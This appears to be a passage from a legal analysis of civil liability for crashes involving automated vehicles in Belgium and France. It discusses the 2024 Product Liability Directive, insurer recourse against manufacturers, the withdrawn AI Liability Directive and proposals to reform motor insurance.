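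Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the new Product Liability Directive into national law. The Belgian government approved a preliminary draft bill on 18 July 2026 and sent it to the Council of State, which advises on legislation, according to the SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre's *Transposition de la directive européenne relative à la responsabilité* (2026). The bill would transpose only part of the directive and add an article to the Judicial Code next to the existing rule on producing documents. In August, Maistriaux, Vandenbussche and Hambückers (2026), in *Belgium moves to transpose new Product Liability Directive*, saw no sign that Belgium would miss the deadline, though parliament had not yet received the bill.

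In France, the justice ministry sent a draft to the Paris Bar for comment in January 2026. Kowalski found it broadly faithful to the directive but noted that it did not expressly cover medically recognised psychological harm, the loss of private data or the liability of makers of software components. After a crash, the omission on software makers might lead to a dispute over whether the victim can sue the supplier of a perception system as well as the carmaker.

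The French timetable is less clear. On 25 November 2026, the government presented a wide-ranging bill to adapt French law to EU rules, but actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* reported on 3 December that parliament had still not adopted the previous such bill. Its summary of the new bill's 52 articles mentions subjects including investment screening, the AI Act and environmental crime, but not product liability.

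If a state misses the deadline for transposing the directive, victims cannot enforce it directly against a private manufacturer, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as the wording allows. French law already treats any movable property as a product, so a court could include software without new legislation. But the Civil Code expressly gives manufacturers a defence for defects that arise after sale, and a court could hardly remove that defence through interpretation.

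### Variant B: the insurer's claim against the manufacturer

In variant B the level 3 system failed to recognise the cyclist. Suppose the motor insurer has paid €30,000 for the injury and lost earnings. Under Article 29bis, a Belgian insurer that has paid takes over the victim's rights (subrogation) against third parties liable under the ordinary rules. French insurers have similar rights, and could also seek to recover what they paid for the bicycle.

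Subrogation was possible under the old directive too. In *Fennia* (2022), a Finnish insurer paid for a fire that started in a coffee machine, then sued Philips, whose brand was on the machine. The Court of Justice accepted that this branding made Philips liable as a producer. The Commission's 2022 draft of the new directive expressly allowed claims by those who take over a victim's rights (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*), and so does the final text.

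Under the 1985 directive, the insurer must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. Medical and wage records make the damage easy to prove. To prove the defect, the insurer would start with data showing that the system was driving, and could add that the weather was clear, the cyclist had a green light and the car did not brake. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a case about a vaccine, the Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, so the insurer need not find the faulty line of code. But the manufacturer may hold the sensor recordings, and the insurer can get them only under national procedural rules. If the mistake came from an update, the manufacturer can also defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the car went into circulation.

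Under the 2024 directive, the insurer would still have to prove the same three things, but the task would be easier. The facts above should make the claim plausible, so the manufacturer would have to disclose the necessary and proportionate recordings, with protection for trade secrets. If it did not, the court would presume a defect. The insurer could also argue that driving into a clearly visible cyclist is an obvious malfunction. The manufacturer would reply that nothing malfunctioned and that the system made a rare mistake of the kind every perception system makes. That reply has some force, because the court would again have to decide how well software must drive. If the court did not find the malfunction obvious, the insurer could still rely on technical complexity and try to show that a defect was likely. Causation would then be easy to prove, since hitting cyclists is a typical result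 of failing to recognise them.

The insurer could recover less from the manufacturer because the driver was watching a film. A third party's conduct does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, but national law governs how those liable share the cost. If a court decided that even a level 3 driver should have been watching the road, the manufacturer could ask the driver's insurer to bear part of the €30,000. The manufacturer's position would be much stronger in variant A, because the system asked for help and the driver ignored it. The insurer would then have to show that the request came too late or was too easy to miss.

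### Will product liability displace motor liability?

De Bruyne and Werbrouck expect product liability to gain importance. Meunier similarly proposes the 2024 directive as the main basis for claims involving AI in general, with the ordinary rules on fault and custody in support. A good argument of principle for this is that the manufacturer can correct a mistake across the whole fleet, whereas the owner usually cannot correct it even in one car.

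In August 2025, as Meunier recounts, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving its Autopilot driver assistance system, which Tesla had marketed as more capable than it was. The jury awarded $329 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Badly injured victims in the United States have a strong reason to sue manufacturers, because compulsory motor insurance there often provides far less than the European minimum.

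A cyclist injured in Belgium or France has much less reason to sue the manufacturer, because the cyclist would need technical evidence to win roughly the same money that the motor insurer must pay anyway. Product liability then matters mainly when the insurer decides whether to seek recourse against the manufacturer.

Insurers will not always seek recourse, because an expert analysis of the software might cost more than the €30,000 at stake in variant B. Recourse becomes more attractive if an insurer has paid for twenty similar crashes involving the same software version, since one analysis could support all the claims. Rights against the manufacturer also normally expire ten years after the car reached the market, and many cars stay on the road longer than that. If a twelve-year-old car crashes, the owner's insurer must still pay the victim but will usually no longer have a product liability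 claim.

If insurers rarely seek recourse against manufacturers, motorists will pay for software defects through their premiums, and manufacturers will have less financial reason to prevent them. More frequent recourse would shift more of the cost to manufacturers, who would probably pass it on in the price of cars. Whether manufacturers become more exposed, as Dheu asks, therefore depends partly on how often insurers decide that a claim is worth bringing. Insurers should bring more claims under the 2024 directive because it makes proof easier, but the increase will be gradual, as newer cars replace those that the 1985 rules still cover.

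Product liability matters more directly to people whose losses the motor schemes do not cover. A Belgian cyclist may need it to claim for damage to the bicycle, though a courier who used the bicycle only for work could not do so under either directive. The person in the driver's seat may need it most. If a level 3 car drives into a wall while its Belgian owner is legitimately reading, and the law still regards the owner as the driver, the manufacturer may be the only realistic source of compensation apart from personal insurance.

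## Does the framework need an overhaul?

Motor insurers already pay most injured road users in Belgium and France, and the 2024 Product Liability Directive will make claims against manufacturers easier. Legislators could go further and write special liability rules for AI in general or for self-driving vehicles. Dheu's main contribution to the debate over such rules is a warning that they are harder to design than they seem.

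Dheu and De Bruyne (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Tort Law*, argue that every policy decision on liability for AI entails several further choices. A recommendation that ignores those choices may be too simple to put into law. They illustrate this with the burden of proof and strict liability. The road examples and the breakdown of the burden of proof below do not come from their article. The breakdown of strict liability follows a 2020 European Parliament draft that they had reviewed earlier.

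### One decision, several choices

A legislator who wants to ease the burden of proof must first decide what courts should presume. Presuming that a driver's fault caused the crash would not help a cyclist who cannot show any fault, such as the Belgian cyclist in variant B, where the level 3 car never prompted its owner to take over. Presuming the fault itself would help more, but the legislator would then have to decide whether the presumption should also benefit a motor insurer that has taken over the cyclist's claim and, unlike the cyclist, may have engineers to consult.

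The value of a presumption also depends on how easily the defendant can rebut it. Under Parliament's draft, as De Bruyne and Dheu describe it, whoever deployed a low-risk AI system had to prove they were not at fault. They could do so by showing they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. If the same rule applied to cars, a careful owner in variant B would still owe nothing for the bicycle.

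The draft imposed strict liability for high-risk systems, and an annex listed these systems and their sectors, including transport. Liability again fell on the deployer, defined as whoever decided on the system's use, controlled the risk and benefited from the operation. De Bruyne and Dheu found this definition broad and unclear. In variant C, the transport company decides when the driverless shuttle runs, but the manufacturer controls much of the risk through its updates, and both make money from the service.

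According to Luik and Kinkar's *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability* (2025), Parliament's final resolution of October 2020 dealt with this by naming two kinds of operator. A "frontend" operator, such as the transport company, has some control over the risk and also benefits from the system. A "backend" operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. The manufacturer might fit that description, but the resolution excluded backend operators whom the Product Liability Directive already covered.

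The draft covered death, injury and damage to property. Soyer and Tettenborn (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, would limit strict liability to death and personal injury, so a cyclist could not use it to claim for a damaged bicycle. Belgium's Article 29bis has roughly the same limit.

The draft required deployers to carry insurance but capped their liability at €10 million for death or injury and €2 million for property. De Bruyne and Dheu thought the caps might be too low in some cases, and a crash involving a full bus could well exceed them. Deployers could also avoid liability by proving force majeure, which is no defence under the loi Badinter. If the draft had replaced French traffic law, some of the victims it was meant to protect would have been worse off.

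These choices affect one another. An insurer can price a capped liability more easily than an unlimited one. A rule that makes the deployer pay even after a cyberattack will raise premiums. Making the manufacturer liable instead of the transport company changes who has to buy the policy.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission took a more cautious route by proposing an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims alongside the new Product Liability Directive. It was concerned about companies as well as victims. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)496* (2022) cites a survey in which liability was the main external obstacle (43%) for companies that planned to adopt AI but had not yet done so.

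The proposal would have allowed courts to order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. The conditions were much the same as under the new Product Liability Directive. If a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed the order, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the relevant duty of care.

There was also a rebuttable presumption of causation. Suppose a transport company neglects to calibrate its shuttle's cameras and the shuttle hits a cyclist. The cyclist would have to prove the neglect, show that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the system, and show that the system's failure to brake led to the injury. The court would then presume that the neglect caused the failure to brake. The company could rebut this by showing, for instance, that shuttles with properly calibrated cameras also failed to brake in similar situations.

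The proposal did not create a new ground for claiming compensation, as Li and Schütte point out, and it left the meaning of fault, damage and causation to national law. Mindy Duffourc, a private law scholar, sees this as its main weakness. In Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, Duffourc argues that the proposal ignored a basic problem with AI, the difficulty of finding any legally responsible person who was at fault.

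De Bruyne and colleagues welcomed both Commission proposals in 2023 but criticised unclear terms, the position of claimants and the uncertain fit with other EU initiatives. They also found many problems of interpretation in the rules on fault. For example, Belgian courts before 2025 required a wrongdoer to have acted freely and been capable of judging the consequences, and the proposal did not make clear whether national courts could keep this requirement.

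Their more fundamental objection was that the Commission was trying to use the Product Liability Directive for every liability problem that AI systems raise, and that the Directive was losing its connection to the idea of a product as a result. A car is obviously a product, so the objection is weaker for vehicles than for, say, a stream of traffic data.

The AI Liability Directive would have changed very little for a crash victim who could already claim from a motor insurer. EU Law Analysis (2023) notes that the directive did not apply to risk-based liability, where the claimant need not prove fault. It would therefore not have affected the cyclist's claim for the broken leg, which does not depend on fault in either Belgium or France.

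They might have helped with the Belgian claim for the bicycle, but only in some circumstances. The presumption concerned the effect of a person's fault on the AI system, so it would probably not have applied in variant A, where the driver's fault was to ignore the system's request for help. The presumption also required proof of a fault, which the cyclist may be unable to provide in variant B. The cyclist would have gained most in variant C, if the transport company had maintained the shuttle badly and kept the records to itself.

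An insurer seeking recourse could also have used the new rules, because they covered anyone who took over a victim's rights. It would usually have preferred to rely on product liability against a manufacturer, so the disclosure rules would have been most useful against a fleet operator.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so that October. Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* links the decision to worries about over-regulation after the United States turned towards deregulation. Duffourc also mentions pressure from large technology companies but thinks the proposal's prospects in Europe had always been uncertain. Luik and Kinkar attribute the withdrawal to differences between national systems of private law.

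Critics of the proposal had wanted different things. Hacker (2022), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, called the Commission's approach half-hearted and preferred a single regulation that would harmonise the rules fully. The European Parliament's study *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025) was published in July, after the withdrawal was announced but before it was formal. It treated harmonising fault rules as politically difficult and unnecessary, and recommended a special strict liability rule instead. After the withdrawal, RAILS, a network for research on AI and law, held a webinar with De Bruyne, Hacker and others on whether the EU should harmonise AI liability at all.

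### Keeping the present rules

The case for leaving traffic law alone rests on compulsory insurance. If an insurer pays an injured cyclist whether a person or a computer was driving, automation leaves the victim no worse off. The insurer can then recover the money from the manufacturer, as it might after a crash caused by a faulty tyre. Legislators can therefore wait to see where the law fails in real crashes, which is safer than guessing.

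The Commission once took this view, writing in its 2018 strategy on automated mobility that "no changes are necessary as regards autonomous vehicles" (quoted in Patti, *The European Road to Autonomous Vehicles*). Patti is sceptical but explains why the position is plausible. Insurers settle many claims through standard procedures, so differences between national liability rules often matter less in practice than on paper. Duffourc is confident that national courts can adapt fault liability to AI, though that argument concerns AI in general.

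However, compulsory insurance covers only liability that exists under national law. Luik and Kinkar warn that where motorists are liable only if they are at fault, fully autonomous vehicles could end up with no motor insurance protection at all, which would defeat the purpose of that insurance.

Belgium and France avoid this result for injured cyclists and pedestrians, so the case for waiting is much stronger there. The case is weaker for damage to the Belgian cyclist's bicycle and for the person in the driver's seat. Patti observes that the owner of an autonomous vehicle becomes a potential victim of their own car, and motor liability insurance may pay that owner nothing.

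### Adjusting the present rules

Luik and Kinkar, two Estonian lawyers, want to keep motor insurance as the victim's first source of compensation and repair its weak points. Conventional and self-driving vehicles will share the roads for many years, and a victim should not have to find out which kind was involved to know where to claim. Motor insurers also have long experience of handling these claims. On this view, the problem is the liability rules behind the insurance, because an owner may be able to avoid liability by arguing that they were not at fault or that a hacker was responsible.

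They would therefore amend the Motor Insurance Directive to make national schemes cover the added risks of autonomous vehicles on the same terms as ordinary ones. In certain cases the owner could no longer rely on a lack of fault or on force majeure. After a cyberattack, for example, the insurer would pay the victim and then pursue the hacker. Insurers will seldom find the hacker, so motorists would share most of that loss through their premiums.

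Luik and Kinkar would also have the insurance cover the liability of an "operator", meaning whoever has effective control over the autonomous system, such as a person who controls a vehicle through an app. The term needs a tighter definition, because a passenger who orders a driverless taxi also uses an app but has no more control over the driving than a passenger on a bus. Luik and Kinkar also see a strong argument for extending motor insurance to the occupants' own injuries, since everyone in a driverless car is in effect a passenger.

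Patti describes a smaller change that a group of scholars in France proposed in 2018. They would define the driver of an autonomous vehicle as the person who starts its operating system, and would not reduce that driver's compensation for contributory negligence. The definition would settle who is liable to other people, but by itself it would not help an owner injured while travelling alone, who would still have nobody to claim from.

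Better access to data would make recourse easier. If the EU adopted a version of the French rule on insurers' access to data, insurers in other member states would not have to argue over whether the system was driving, though the data would not show why the system failed.

The main difficulty with this approach is political. Luik and Kinkar accept that their amendments would partly harmonise national rules on civil liability, and they say that legal fragmentation defeated the AI Liability Directive. Their amendments would go further than that proposal, which dealt only with evidence and proof, by determining who has to pay. It helps that member states have accepted common rules on motor insurance since the 1970s and would be extending a system they already run.

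The directive's timetable is slow. The Commission has until 24 December 2030 to report on how the directive works for autonomous vehicles, and Luik and Kinkar expect fully autonomous cars to be on the roads by then.

### Replacing them with a special regime

Supporters of a special regime doubt that insurance bought by motorists makes sense once nobody drives, because the manufacturer, not the occupant, can correct the software. If people summon cars instead of owning them, there may be no motorist to buy the policy, and the manufacturer would then be the natural party to insure the vehicle.

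Patti reaches this conclusion for the distant future, when only autonomous vehicles use the roads. Manufacturers would have to carry insurance, and a vehicle without it could not move. For the near future, Patti recommends only minor amendments to product liability. Patti examines possible changes such as abolishing the development-risk defence and requiring manufacturers to monitor products after sale. The 2024 directive does not fully adopt either change.

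Others favour no-fault insurance, which pays without anyone having to establish liability. *Liability for Damage Caused by Autonomous Vehicles*, by Engelhard and Bruin, examines the law of six countries, including Belgium and France, and identifies three possible models for reform. Luik and Kinkar report that a 2018 study for the European Parliament cites Engelhard and Bruin as supporting a no-fault model at EU level. They also quote Anastas Punev, who would combine compulsory no-fault insurance with a shift of liability to the manufacturer.

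Luik and Kinkar concede that a new no-fault scheme might be easier to draft than their own amendments. They reject it because two compensation systems would operate on the same roads, with different deadlines and different amounts for the same injury. The boundary between the two systems would also be awkward to draw. They imagine carmakers selling higher levels of automation by subscription, so that a car could be level 3 one month and level 5 the next. After a crash, two insurers might then argue about which mode was active while the victim waited for the answer.

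This objection is strong while traffic remains mixed, but much weaker in the future that Patti describes. Some of their other arguments are less convincing. They say that compulsory insurance for manufacturers would often pay nothing, because the manufacturer could rely on the development-risk defence and the insurer is liable only if the manufacturer is. But a legislature that creates a special regime can exclude the defence. They also expect no-fault insurance to make people careless. It might make them careless about maintenance, but it can't affect how they drive when the vehicle is driving itself.

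### Where Dheu stands

Dheu's writings do not settle which of these courses to take. On the 2019 poster, Dheu set out to find criteria for a "flexible and balanced liability allocation framework", an aim that supporters of all three could share. The abstract of *Autonomous vehicles crashing the law* says that conclusions and recommendations will follow but does not state them.

De Bruyne and Dheu criticised Parliament's draft for proposing a single regime for all kinds of AI without taking account of existing liability rules in individual sectors. They also objected that leaving terms such as force majeure and due diligence to national law undermined the aim of harmonisation. They thought the 1985 Product Liability Directive needed several amendments, whereas the Commission had earlier taken the view that nothing needed to change.

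These comments count against one general liability rule for AI, but they are compatible with two different policies for cars. To account for the special features of road traffic, a legislator might keep the existing motor schemes and repair them, or write a new regime for autonomous vehicles alone. In the abstract of their Belgian chapter, Dheu and colleagues take no position on whether Belgium should create such a regime.
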